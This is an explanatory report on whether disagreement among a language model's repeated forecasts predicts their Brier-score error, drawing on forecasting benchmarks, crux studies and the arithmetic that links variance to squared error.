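# Does the Spread of a Language Model's Sampled Forecasts Predict Its Error?

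## Sampled forecasts, resolved questions and the Brier score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event from a description of it and some background. The estimate usually changes when the same model is asked the same question again. Many developers of automated forecasters average these estimates. But their spread might also be useful, because the model may be more likely to be wrong when its estimates lie far apart. Researchers can test this guess, since they can eventually check whether most events happened.

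A template from *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Chen and colleagues, can be used to form the question "Will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10% over this month's figure by a given date?" In an invented example, one model answers this question five times and returns 8%, 12%, 15%, 15% and 25%. Each answer is a sampled forecast, and K runs produce K sampled forecasts, p1 to pK. Their average, the mean forecast m, is 15% in this example. Their spread s is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from m, or about 5.6 percentage points here.

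Metaculus, a forecasting platform that holds tournaments for automated forecasters ("bots"), publishes the prompt that its in-house bots use. The prompt contains the question, the background, the exact criteria for a yes, a digest of recent news and today's date. The model must then state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no, one that ends in yes, and finally a probability between 0 and 100. The model therefore writes several passages of reasoning before it gives a probability, and these passages will differ in a second run. Some developers routinely collect several runs. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, says the bot aggregates multiple runs. The spread of such a system's forecasts can be computed without extra runs.

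### How a question resolves

A binary forecasting question has a yes or no outcome and written criteria for deciding which occurred. The question resolves once someone has checked the criteria, and its outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Karger and colleagues built their benchmark from two types of question. Dataset questions, like the one about Niger, resolve against a public data series, in this case a database of conflict and protest called ACLED. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and resolve when the platform announces a result. Until then, Karger and colleagues score a market question provisionally, by the squared distance between the forecast and the crowd's forecast from the day before. This is sensible for a leaderboard that updates every night, but testing whether spread predicts error requires resolved questions, because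 error is measured against the outcome, not the crowd's forecast. Some questions take a long time to resolve, as the dataset questions have eight horizons ranging from seven days to ten years. Researchers who don't want to wait therefore use questions about the past, and risk leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data or its search results.

### The Brier score and calibration

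The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome:

(f − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In the Niger example, the mean forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 if the event does not happen and 0.7225 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Leaning towards one outcome therefore gives a good chance of a very low score, but also a small chance of a very high one.

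The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Statisticians call such a score "strictly proper". Suppose that events like this one happen 15 times in 100. A forecaster who always answers 15% will average 0.1275, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.1375 from always answering 5% or the 0.15 from always answering 30%. If the score were the plain distance from the outcome, always answering 15% would average 0.255, while always answering 0% would average 0.15. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives this incentive for honesty as the reason for preferring the Brier score.

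They also find the Brier score's units hard to read, and propose a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, on which a constant 50% forecast scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. They say the index is also strictly proper. A reader objected under their post that on a single question the index reduces to the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards a flat 0% forecast. The objection seems right, though it hardly matters for averages over hundreds of questions. The squared score is safer for judging forecasts one question at a time, as a test of spread requires.

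The honest forecaster in this example still averages 0.1275 rather than zero. About one time in seven the event happens and the score is 0.7225, even though nothing was wrong with the forecast. A bad score on one question is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast, and any claim about what predicts error needs evidence from many questions.

Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance and 45 of them happen. The average Brier score is 0.27, whereas forecasting 45% for every event would have scored 0.2475. Poor calibration therefore added 0.0225 to the score, which is the square of the gap between 0.30 and 0.45.

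Being calibrated is not enough, though. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard decomposition of the average Brier score, which comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration penalty just described. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and is unrelated to questions resolving. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes split between yes and no. A forecaster who gives every question the overall frequency of yes is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution. That forecaster can still get a fairly good score when most outcomes are the same, which is why Li and colleagues compare every model with this constant forecast, the base rate.

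Li and colleagues gave four Claude models only the text of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without search or news. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, the models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, a small but real improvement on the base rate's score of roughly 0.216. The scores may overstate the improvement, since three of the four models have listed training cutoffs after the start of that period.

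### How good automated forecasters are in late 2026

With search, better prompts and several models working together, the best systems are now roughly level with expert humans on questions that resolve within months. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it no longer found a statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. For the top system, from the firm Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which does not rule out a difference. On Metaculus, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain, compared with 20.03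 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, although Hindustan Times notes in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. In 2024 Karger and colleagues had found the experts clearly ahead of the best model, and as recently as spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points.

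In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity because the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the forecasts are old and plans a new round of human forecasts. This objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so its near-tie is better evidence than the ForecastBench result.

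Good Judgment also complains that some models see a market price along with the question. The forecasts of one such model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. A model that copies a good price would give almost the same forecast on every run and would also score well. Its low spread would then accompany low error, but the model's own reasoning would have little to do with it.

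Most people use general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, rather than the specialised systems at the top of these tables. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts the general models about six months behind the specialised ones.

### From scattered answers to scattered probabilities

The model's forecasts on the Niger question had a mean of 15% and a spread of 5.6 points. If the same model returned 2%, 4%, 9%, 20% and 40% on a second question, the mean would again be 15%, but the spread would be about 14 points. On either question, the mean forecast will score 0.7225 if the event happens and 0.0225 if it doesn't. So for scattered samples to mark a worse forecast, the event must happen more often on questions like the second. If it happened 25% of the time instead of 15%, for example, the average score on those questions would be 0.1975 instead of 0.1275.

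The idea came from work on questions with known answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve the same arithmetic or reasoning problem many times, sampling a new chain of steps each time, and took the most common final answer, which improved accuracy. That answer was also right more often when more of the runs agreed on it, so disagreement could serve as a rough warning of error.

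Counting identical answers works for numbers but not for sentences, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "the capital is Paris". *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead groups sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers divide among them. Ten answers in one group give an entropy of zero, ten answers in groups of seven, two and one give about 0.8, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.3. High entropy was a useful sign of wrong answers across several sets of factual questions.

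We should expect this because a factual question of this kind has one right answer. If ten samples fall into three incompatible groups, at least two of the groups are wrong, and we can know this without looking up the answer.

Disagreement between forecasts does not prove that any of them is false. If one run answers 8% and another answers 25%, the outcome in Niger will only determine which scores better. Each sample already expresses uncertainty, whereas "Paris" is a flat assertion. The runs also have no correct answer to converge on when the question is asked. A model that has the capital of France firmly in its training data will keep returning it, but even an ideal forecaster with all the available evidence would give a probability for next month's protests, and would sometimes get a Brier score of 0.7225. The spread of forecasts may still carry information about error, but the success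 of semantic entropy on trivia does not establish that it does.

Spread also differs from the doubt that a forecast expresses, though the two are easy to confuse. In the factual setting they are nearly the same, because a bare answer carries no probability and the spread across runs has to serve as the measure of doubt. A forecast is already a probability. If a model answers 50% all five times, its spread is zero but its doubt is at its maximum. If it answers 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the spread is about 28 points and the mean forecast is still 50%. A mean forecast of 50% scores exactly 0.25 however the question resolves, so on questions where the mean is 50% there is no difference in error for the spread to predict.

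Five answers of 2% also have no spread, and they express almost no doubt that the event won't happen. If it does happen, the Brier score is 0.9604, close to the worst possible score of 1, and neither the spread nor the probabilities themselves would have indicated such a large error.

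## Why repeated forecasts of the same event differ

The five forecasts on the Niger question ranged from 8% to 25%. If only the run that returned 25% had found a report of a planned general strike, the spread of 5.6 points would mostly reflect luck in searching. If all five runs had read the same news, the spread would instead reflect how much the model's interpretation of the same facts varies. Whether spread predicts error may well depend on which of these it measures, so we need to know why the runs differ.

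### Tokens, prompts, searches and models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The first few draws may determine whether the reasoning opens with, for example, last year's protests or a recent curfew, and the rest of the argument builds on that opening. Two runs with identical input can therefore produce different forecasts.

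Developers set the temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token and the spread almost disappears, but the forecast is no more trustworthy. A five-point spread therefore means different things at different temperatures. With everything else fixed, the spread from random token choice shows how many conclusions the model can reach from the same input. A wide spread may mean that the evidence is mixed, or only that the model reasons erratically. A narrow spread doesn't show that the evidence is sufficient, because a fact missing from the input is missing from every run.

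The wording of the prompt can change a forecast more than random sampling does. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) includes a full run of an automated forecaster on whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before 1 May 2026. On 1 March the system searched the web, condensed the results into two briefs, and gave them to one small model, gpt-5-nano, under three prompts. The "outside view" and "inside view" prompts each produced 8%, and a contrarian prompt produced 46%, for a standard deviation of about 18 points. The system averaged the three forecasts to 16% on a log-odds scale, which gives less weight to the 46% than a plain average would. After a critique step, it issued a final forecast of 10%, which doesn't show how much the three forecasts differed.

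In this case the disagreement did point to a mistake. The briefs gave a bankruptcy rate of about 46% over 24 months for airlines in similar financial trouble, and the contrarian estimate stayed at that rate although the question covered only two months. If the risk were even over time, the rate would imply about 5% for two months. But all three estimates were also based partly on the claim that Frontier had not filed by 1 May, a date two months in the future. That error was in the brief used for all three, so the spread between prompts could not expose it. Spread between prompts shows how sensitive a forecast is to framing, and some of it is deliberate, since a prompt for a contrarian view tends to produce one.

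Search results differ between runs because the model may write different queries and the web changes. The resulting spread shows how much the forecast depends on which pages the search returned. A developer can often reduce this spread, for example by pooling the pages from all the runs and asking the model to forecast again.

Models differ in their training data, skills and biases. When they disagree, the question may be one where background knowledge matters. But if one model consistently forecasts ten points higher than another, that gap adds to the spread on every question, easy or hard. The spread between models is therefore informative about error only as far as it varies between questions.

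### Six forecasts from one pipeline

Many forecasting systems vary several of these things at once. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that builds its answer from six forecasts. A model first writes search queries based on the question and on sub-questions, so a question about an election also leads to searches on campaign finance. Two news services return articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and summarises the ones that pass. The system then gives the question and the 15 most relevant summaries to two versions of GPT-4.

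The first version is a standard GPT-4, which answers once under each of three prompts. The best of these prompts instructs the model to restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, and check its probability for overconfidence and against historical base rates. Halawi and colleagues chose the three prompts from 15 candidates by their Brier scores on a separate set of questions. The second version is a GPT-4 that they trained further on examples of good forecasts. It receives the question and the summaries without instructions on how to reason, and produces three samples at a temperature of 0.5. The system combines the six forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of the most extreme values. On 914 test questions, its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 of the human crowds on the forecasting platforms. It slightly outperformed the crowd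 only when it could choose when to forecast.

The trimmed mean was the most accurate of five ways of combining the forecasts, but the spread of all six would be hard to interpret as a measure of doubt. Suppose the three prompts return 10%, 20% and 30%, and the three samples from the further-trained model do the same. The mean is 20% and the spread is about 8 points. If all three prompts instead return 28% and all three samples return 12%, the mean and spread are about the same, but the spread now comes entirely from disagreement between the two models.

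Separating the two groups helps only partly. The two versions of GPT-4 also differ in their instructions and in how recent their training data is, so a gap between the groups has at least three possible causes. Each of the three prompts runs only once, so a difference between prompts could come from random token choice. Only the three samples from the further-trained model vary for a single reason, and they may be close together partly because of the training. To keep that model from becoming overconfident, Halawi and colleagues trained it only on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd while staying within 15 points of it, and averaged each target forecast with the crowd's. A model trained this way may give similar answers on every run because it has learned to stay near a crowd's likely forecast, whether or not that forecast is right.

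The six forecasts also share one set of article summaries, so their spread leaves out variation in search results. This is a large omission, because the news improved accuracy more than the extra training did. Removing the further-trained model raised the system's Brier score from 0.179 to 0.186, and removing the news as well raised it to 0.206.

### Twelve models, three runs each

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) varied the model in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4. They collected the forecasts within two days of each question opening, in late 2023, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training. Every model received the same prompt and answered each question three times at its default settings. They obtained 1,007 of a possible 1,116 forecasts, because some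 models were unavailable or declined to answer. The machine crowd's forecast on each question was the median of all the forecasts obtained for it.

The machine crowd had an average Brier score of 0.20. The human crowd's median forecasts, drawn from 925 tournament participants, scored 0.19, and the difference was far from statistically significant. With only 31 questions, this is weak evidence that the two crowds are equally good. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded from a further test that the crowds were equivalent to within 0.081 Brier points, but that margin is larger than the machine crowd's lead over always answering 50%.

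The study is often useful as an argument for combining models, though its results are mixed. GPT-4, which scored 0.15, and two other models each beat the crowd they belonged to. The weakest model, Cohere's Coral, scored 0.38, much worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Similarly, when Halawi and colleagues tested models without news, a trimmed mean across models scored 0.208, the same as their best single model. Adding a poor forecaster widens the spread on many questions, and the extra width may reflect that forecaster more than the questions.

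The models also all leaned towards yes. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Spread cannot reveal a bias that all the models share.

Each model in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) answered each question three times, so the study could have shown how much of the disagreement arises within a model and how much between models. The within-model part is the average variance of the three runs by the same model on the same question. The between-model part is the variance of the models' averages, less a small correction for the noise that remains in an average of three. Schoenegger and colleagues don't report either. They give a standard deviation of 21 points for all 1,007 forecasts together, which also includes differences between questions, and the standard deviations they list for each model are for its Brier scores, not its forecasts. If most of the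 disagreement lies between models, someone who samples only one model will see its runs agree closely on questions where another model would have given a very different answer. The data needed to separate the two parts seem to be available, since the London School of Economics's record of the paper lists a public dataset. Some of the difference between models would reflect a difference in evidence, because three of the models had internet access and the others did not.

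A second study by Schoenegger and colleagues gave every run the same strong hint, the human crowd's median forecast for the question. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast the same 31 questions three times, then revised their forecasts after seeing the median. Brier scores improved from 0.17 to 0.14 for GPT-4 and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Claude 2. A plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median did better still, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

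Both models moved their first forecasts more when those forecasts were further from the human median, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. This doesn't necessarily mean the models weighed the median carefully, because a model that simply copied it would show a correlation of 1. Revising towards a shared median can also narrow the spread. Suppose three runs give 20%, 40% and 60%, and each moves halfway towards a human median of 30%. The revised forecasts are 25%, 35% and 45%, so the spread halves from about 16 points to about 8, even if the median is badly wrong.

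The models in this second study gave their forecasts as ranges, such as 30% to 45%. When the human median fell inside a model's range, the model usually narrowed the range after receiving the median. A range shows the uncertainty stated in a single run. Schoenegger and colleagues do not report the spread across runs, which is a different measure. Narrower ranges did not clearly indicate better accuracy, since Claude 2 gave narrower ranges than GPT-4 but had worse first forecasts.

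### The facts on which runs disagree

A spread of 18 points shows how far apart the runs are, but not what they disagree about. Reber and colleagues looked for the disagreement in the runs' written reasoning. They define a crux as a factual sub-question that runs answer differently, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For a bankruptcy forecast, a crux might be whether the company has enough cash to last the year.

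The study used two sets of forecasts, all made before the outcomes were known. One covers 15 events on Metaculus, from a German state election to the timing of the Cannes film festival's programme, with about 30 runs per event. Each run did its own searching, as in the Frontier example. The other set covers 59 games in the 2026 American college basketball tournament. For these, the system searched the web once for each team and stored three scouting reports: one in the style of a traditional analyst, one statistical, and one on how to beat the team. Each run read one report on each team, so there were nine runs per game, one for each possible pair of reports.

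To find the cruxes, a model compares two runs at a time. It lists the claims, assumptions and intermediate conclusions in each, notes where they differ, and writes each difference as a neutral yes-or-no question that the two runs would answer differently. Nine runs make 36 pairs, which produced about 160 cruxes per basketball game, many of them repeats. A second, cheaper model then scores whether settling one crux would settle another, and a clustering step groups the matching cruxes. A typical game had 28 distinct cruxes after nine runs, and the number was still rising. For Metaculus questions, the number seemed to level off at about five.

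Discovering cruxes, the points where analysts disagree, takes many runs, so Reber and colleagues tested whether a model could predict them beforehand. For basketball, gpt-5.4-nano, which had also made the forecasts, read all six reports on a game and predicted where analysts would disagree. For Metaculus, a larger model, gpt-5.4, saw only the text of the question. They then took 25 predicted and 25 discovered cruxes for each game or event and grouped those with the same meaning. In basketball, only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% when they randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the same 50 cruxes. For Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% with the original labels and 70.9% with shuffled ones.

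Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle, which makes the result sound harsher than it is. The shuffle gives the overlap we would expect if both lists came from the same pool, so the shortfall means that the lists differ systematically. The predicted cruxes may still be sensible questions about the event, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge. Cruxes drawn from one finished run came much closer to the shuffled figure in basketball (18.8% against 25.1%) and matched it on Metaculus.

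Poor self-knowledge is not the main reason for the failure to predict cruxes, because models did only about one percentage point better on their own forecasts than on another model's. Vague wording explains at most part of the gap between predicted and discovered cruxes. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while a discovered one was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a particular earlier game. When Reber and colleagues asked for predictions that specific, the model gave them, but the overlap with the discovered cruxes did not rise. On Metaculus questions, the predicting model had not seen the search results, so it could hardly have known which details the runs would pick up.

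A form of that last explanation may also apply to basketball. In the condensed reports that Reber and colleagues print, the 23 turnovers appear only in the traditional analyst's report on Iowa State. The team's record also varies, with 27 wins and 7 losses in two reports and 26 and 6 in the third. Runs given different reports could therefore "disagree" about a fact because one report included it and another left it out. A model given all the reports together would not necessarily predict that disagreement. Reber and colleagues raise this possibility, and their design cannot rule it out.

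The study's main limitation for the question of whether spread predicts error is that it never connects cruxes to the forecasts' probabilities or Brier scores. It counts every crux equally, whether the crux would move the forecast by 30 points or not at all. There is also good reason to think that runs can disagree about facts yet give similar probabilities. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine runs picked the same winner but differed on factual points. One run may pick a team because it forecasts few turnovers, while another forecasts many turnovers and picks the same team for its rebounding. The spread of their probabilities could then be close to zero even though their reasons conflict.

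Reber and colleagues mention one benchmark, CruxBench, that weighs cruxes by their consequences. It scores a sub-question by how far a prediction market's price moves when the answer arrives. The best model scored 0.016 bits, slightly above the 0.007 bits from choosing the moment at random. The benchmark measures how news affects a market, but it doesn't test whether a model's runs disagree more when its forecast is worse.

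### Fixed evidence and live search

When each run does its own search, two forecasts can differ because the runs found different evidence or because they weighed the same evidence differently. Giving every run the same documents removes the first cause. Any remaining spread must come from the model and its instructions, and two models can be compared on how consistently each interprets the same documents.

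The basketball forecasts achieve this only in part. All the runs draw on one stored set of reports, but no two runs on a game read the same pair. The three-by-three layout still makes it possible to estimate the effect of each report. If all three runs that read the statistical report on Iowa State favour Iowa State, and the other six do not, that report is probably responsible. The remaining variation could come from random token choice or from the way two particular reports combine. Running each pair several times would separate these two causes.

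The same idea would work for live search. A developer could save the results of five separate searches and run the model five times on each. The variation among runs that share a search would show how much the forecasts differ when the evidence is the same, and the variation between the averages for each search would show how much they depend on the search results. If the variation between searches is much larger, pooling the search results is an obvious remedy. If the variation within searches is larger, pooling is less likely to help, and changing the model or the prompt might work better.

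With fixed evidence, however, any mistake in the stored documents reaches every run. The Frontier forecaster's three prompts shared a brief, so all three relied on the same impossible claim about 1 May. A fresh search might not have repeated that claim, and the resulting disagreement would have been a reason to check it.

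## Measures of spread and their arithmetic link to the Brier score

The Frontier forecaster's three prompts returned 8%, 8% and 46%. If they had returned 1%, 1% and 9%, the standard deviation would have been 4 points instead of 18. But on the log-odds scale, which that system used to average its forecasts, the two sets have the same spread. Anyone who claims that spread predicts error therefore has to specify how they measured spread. They also have to account for the ways the Brier score links spread and error arithmetically, which hold for every forecaster, good or bad.

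### Four measures of disagreement

The usual measure is the standard deviation s. For K samples with mean m, it is

s = √( [(p1 − m)² + ... + (pK − m)²] / K )

Many textbooks divide by K − 1 instead, which would raise the spread on the Niger question from 5.6 to 6.3 points. That better estimates how much the model's forecasts would vary over infinitely many runs. Dividing by K describes only the runs at hand, and it makes the link to the Brier score exact.

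The range is the highest sample minus the lowest, or 17 points for Niger. It depends on only two of the samples and tends to grow as a developer adds runs. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the range averages about 23 points over five runs and 31 points over ten. Ranges are therefore comparable only between questions with the same number of runs.

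Spread in log-odds is the standard deviation of the samples after converting each one to ln(p / (1 − p)). This turns 50% into 0, 5% into −2.9 and 1% into −4.6, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A forecast of exactly 0% becomes minus infinity, so a developer who uses this measure has to set a floor. The floor matters because the distance from 1% to 0.1% is greater than the distance from 50% to 10%, and whether a model outputs 1% or 0.1% may be fairly arbitrary.

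The last measure uses entropy, which we met earlier as a way to describe how evenly sampled answers divide into groups. For a single probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a forecast is zero at 0% and 100% and reaches its maximum, 0.69, at 50%. The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the mean forecast minus the average entropy of the samples. If every sample is 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the difference is zero. If half the samples are 0% and half are 100%, the mean has an entropy of 0.69 and the samples have none, so the difference is 0.69, its maximum. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used this measure, also called Jensen–Shannon divergence, to compare the forecasts of pairs of models.

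The four measures rank disagreements differently. If two runs return 1% and 5% on one question, and 45% and 55% on another, which question has the larger spread depends on the measure.

| Measure | 1% and 5% | 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 5 points |
| Range | 4 points | 10 points |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Entropy of the mean minus mean entropy | 0.0075 | 0.0050 |

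The standard deviation and the range are larger for forecasts of 45% and 55% than for forecasts of 1% and 5%, while the log-odds and entropy measures are larger for 1% and 5%. Moving from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by more than five, but moving from 45% to 55% multiplies them by only about one and a half. When the samples are close together, with mean m and standard deviation s, the spread in log-odds is roughly s / (m(1 − m)) and the entropy difference is roughly s² / (2m(1 − m)). For the same s, both are therefore larger when m is near 0% or 100%.

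### Choosing a measure to match the score

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, regard this enlargement as a fault. They argue that a measure of a forecaster's ignorance should depend on how far apart the samples are and should not change when all the samples shift by the same amount. The variance s² meets this requirement, but the entropy difference grows as the samples move towards 0% or 100%, which they consider a change in the wrong direction.

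This argument assumes that a four-point gap matters equally at every probability. It doesn't for an insurer, because the fair price of cover against a 5% risk is five times the price for a 1% risk. I think it's better to choose a measure of spread based on the score it is supposed to predict.

Mantic, the London firm where Aitchison and colleagues work, measures disagreement by how much the forecasters' scores would differ under each possible outcome, using Metaculus's logarithmic scores. Forecasts of 1% and 5% are 232 points apart if the event happens and 6 points apart if it doesn't, while forecasts of 45% and 55% are 29 points apart either way. With Brier scores, the forecasts of 1% and 5% differ by 0.078 if the event happens and 0.002 if it doesn't, while the forecasts of 45% and 55% differ by 0.10 either way. A disagreement between 1% and 5% can therefore matter much more than one between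 45% and 55% under the logarithmic score, but it matters less under the Brier score whatever the outcome.

Sale and colleagues show that the variance relates to squared error exactly as the entropy difference relates to the logarithmic score. Since this report measures error with the Brier score, s is the natural measure of spread. Someone who scores forecasts logarithmically would have good reason to use the entropy difference instead.

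Machine-learning researchers often interpret the entropy difference more strongly, as the part of a model's uncertainty that better knowledge could remove. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that it measures this poorly. Samples spread evenly from 0% to 100% look like complete ignorance, so a measure of ignorance should be at its maximum for them. The entropy difference is only 0.19 for such samples, compared with 0.69 when half are 0% and half are 100%. The variance is also lower for the even spread, at 0.083 compared with 0.25. This is a serious problem for a measure of ignorance but not for a measure of disagreement, because samples split between 0% and 100% disagree as much as possible.

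The stronger interpretation requires the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, to be random, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Five runs of one language model all use the same parameters, which is another reason not to apply this interpretation to repeated runs. Their disagreement shows how the model's output varies, but we need more evidence to show that this variation reflects what the model doesn't know.

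Developers can also compute a standard deviation from a single run. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, use the probability the model assigns to each number it could give as its answer. They take the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, as the forecast and the weighted standard deviation as its uncertainty. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the answer 10%, 0.3 to 20% and 0.1 to 40%, the forecast is 16% and the uncertainty is about 9 percentage points.

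The weighted standard deviation can differ greatly from the spread across runs. Soru and Marshall set the temperature to its minimum and found that repeated runs then differed by no more than one percentage point, however large the weighted standard deviation. The measure also depends on what the model wrote before giving its forecast. If a model reasons for a page and concludes that the chance is about 10%, it may give nearly all the weight to 10%, even though another run would have concluded 40%. Soru and Marshall used the uncertainties in a correction step and reported a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 test events, but didn't report whether the more uncertain forecasts had larger errors.

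### How noisy a spread from a few runs is

A spread from five runs is only an estimate of the spread we would get from endless runs, and it is a poor one. For samples that are roughly normal, the typical error in an estimated standard deviation, as a share of the true value, is about

1 / √(2(K − 1))

This is 35% for five runs, 24% for ten and 10% for fifty. MathWorld's exact formula for normal samples gives almost the same figures.

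Suppose the forecasts on some question would have a standard deviation of 10 points over infinitely many runs. The standard deviation of five runs will fall between 3 and 15 points about 95% of the time. With fifty runs, that interval narrows to between 8 and 12 points. If we divide by K when computing the standard deviation, small samples also underestimate it on average, by about 16% for five runs and 8% for ten. A system that makes ten runs per question will therefore show a larger spread on average than an identical system that makes five.

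The Niger question and the question we compared it with earlier had spreads of 5.6 and 14 points, from five runs each. If the true spreads were equal and the forecasts normally distributed, one measured spread would still be at least 2.5 times the other in about one pair in ten. A developer who flags individual questions because of their spread over five runs will often be responding to chance.

This noise also makes spread look less useful than it is. Suppose true spreads vary between questions by about half their average. Noise would then shrink any correlation between spread and error by roughly a fifth with five runs per question, but by only 2% or 3% with fifty. A weak correlation in a study with few runs might therefore understate the real one, though losing a fifth wouldn't make a strong correlation negligible.

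Language models' forecasts are often far from normally distributed, which can make the problem worse. Suppose a model returns 8% in nine runs out of ten and 46% in the tenth. Its true spread is about 11 points. But five runs will all return 8% nearly 60% of the time, and the measured spread will then be zero. If exactly one of the five returns 46%, the measured spread will be 15 points. Wimmer and colleagues make a similar point about ensembles of neural networks, which rarely have more than five to ten members because each one is expensive to train. Such small ensembles tend to miss the less likely predictions, and this affects the measure of disagreement most. Extra runs of a language model cost much less than extra training, so forecasters can often reduce this problem by running the model more times.

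### The average sample and the mean forecast

Spread has one connection with error that needs no experiment. Take any sample pk and split its distance from the outcome o into two parts:

pk − o = (pk − m) + (m − o)

Squaring both sides gives

(pk − o)² = (pk − m)² + (m − o)² + 2(pk − m)(m − o)

Now average this over all K samples. The average of (pk − m)² is s², by definition. The term (m − o)² is the same for every sample, so it stays as it is. The last term disappears, because the distances of the samples from their own mean add up to zero. This leaves

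average Brier score of the samples = Brier score of m + s²

This is the ambiguity decomposition, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the 1990s. It holds for every question, whatever the outcome and however bad the forecasts. Issuing one sample at random therefore gives a Brier score that is, on average, s² higher (worse) than issuing the mean.

For example, suppose a model's sampled forecasts are 10%, 15%, 15%, 15% and 20% on question A, and 2%, 5%, 10%, 18% and 40% on question B. Both sets have a mean of 15%.

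| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread s | 3.2 points | 13.6 points |
| s² | 0.0010 | 0.0186 |
| If the event does not happen: Brier score of m | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| If the event does not happen: average score of one sample | 0.0235 | 0.0411 |
| If the event happens: Brier score of m | 0.7225 | 0.7225 |
| If the event happens: average score of one sample | 0.7235 | 0.7411 |

The wider spread on question B makes a single sample score worse by construction, but doesn't change the score of the mean forecast, m. Anyone who tests whether spread predicts error by scoring single samples will therefore always find some connection, because s² is part of the error they are measuring. The test is only informative if they score m.

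The identity also lets us estimate spread from published scores. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten, so the average s² in that system was about 0.004.

If the runs vary independently with a true variance of σ², the mean of K runs has a variance of σ² / K, and its expected Brier score exceeds that of an average over infinitely many runs by the same amount. Five runs therefore achieve 80% of the improvement that averaging can give over a single run, and ten achieve 90%. This fits what Alur and colleagues found on prediction-market questions, where the score improved sharply between one and five forecasts and only modestly from five to fifteen. The calculation leaves out the error that would remain even with infinitely many runs, which averaging can't remove.

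It is easy to misread the decomposition when we rearrange it:

Brier score of m = average Brier score of the samples − s²

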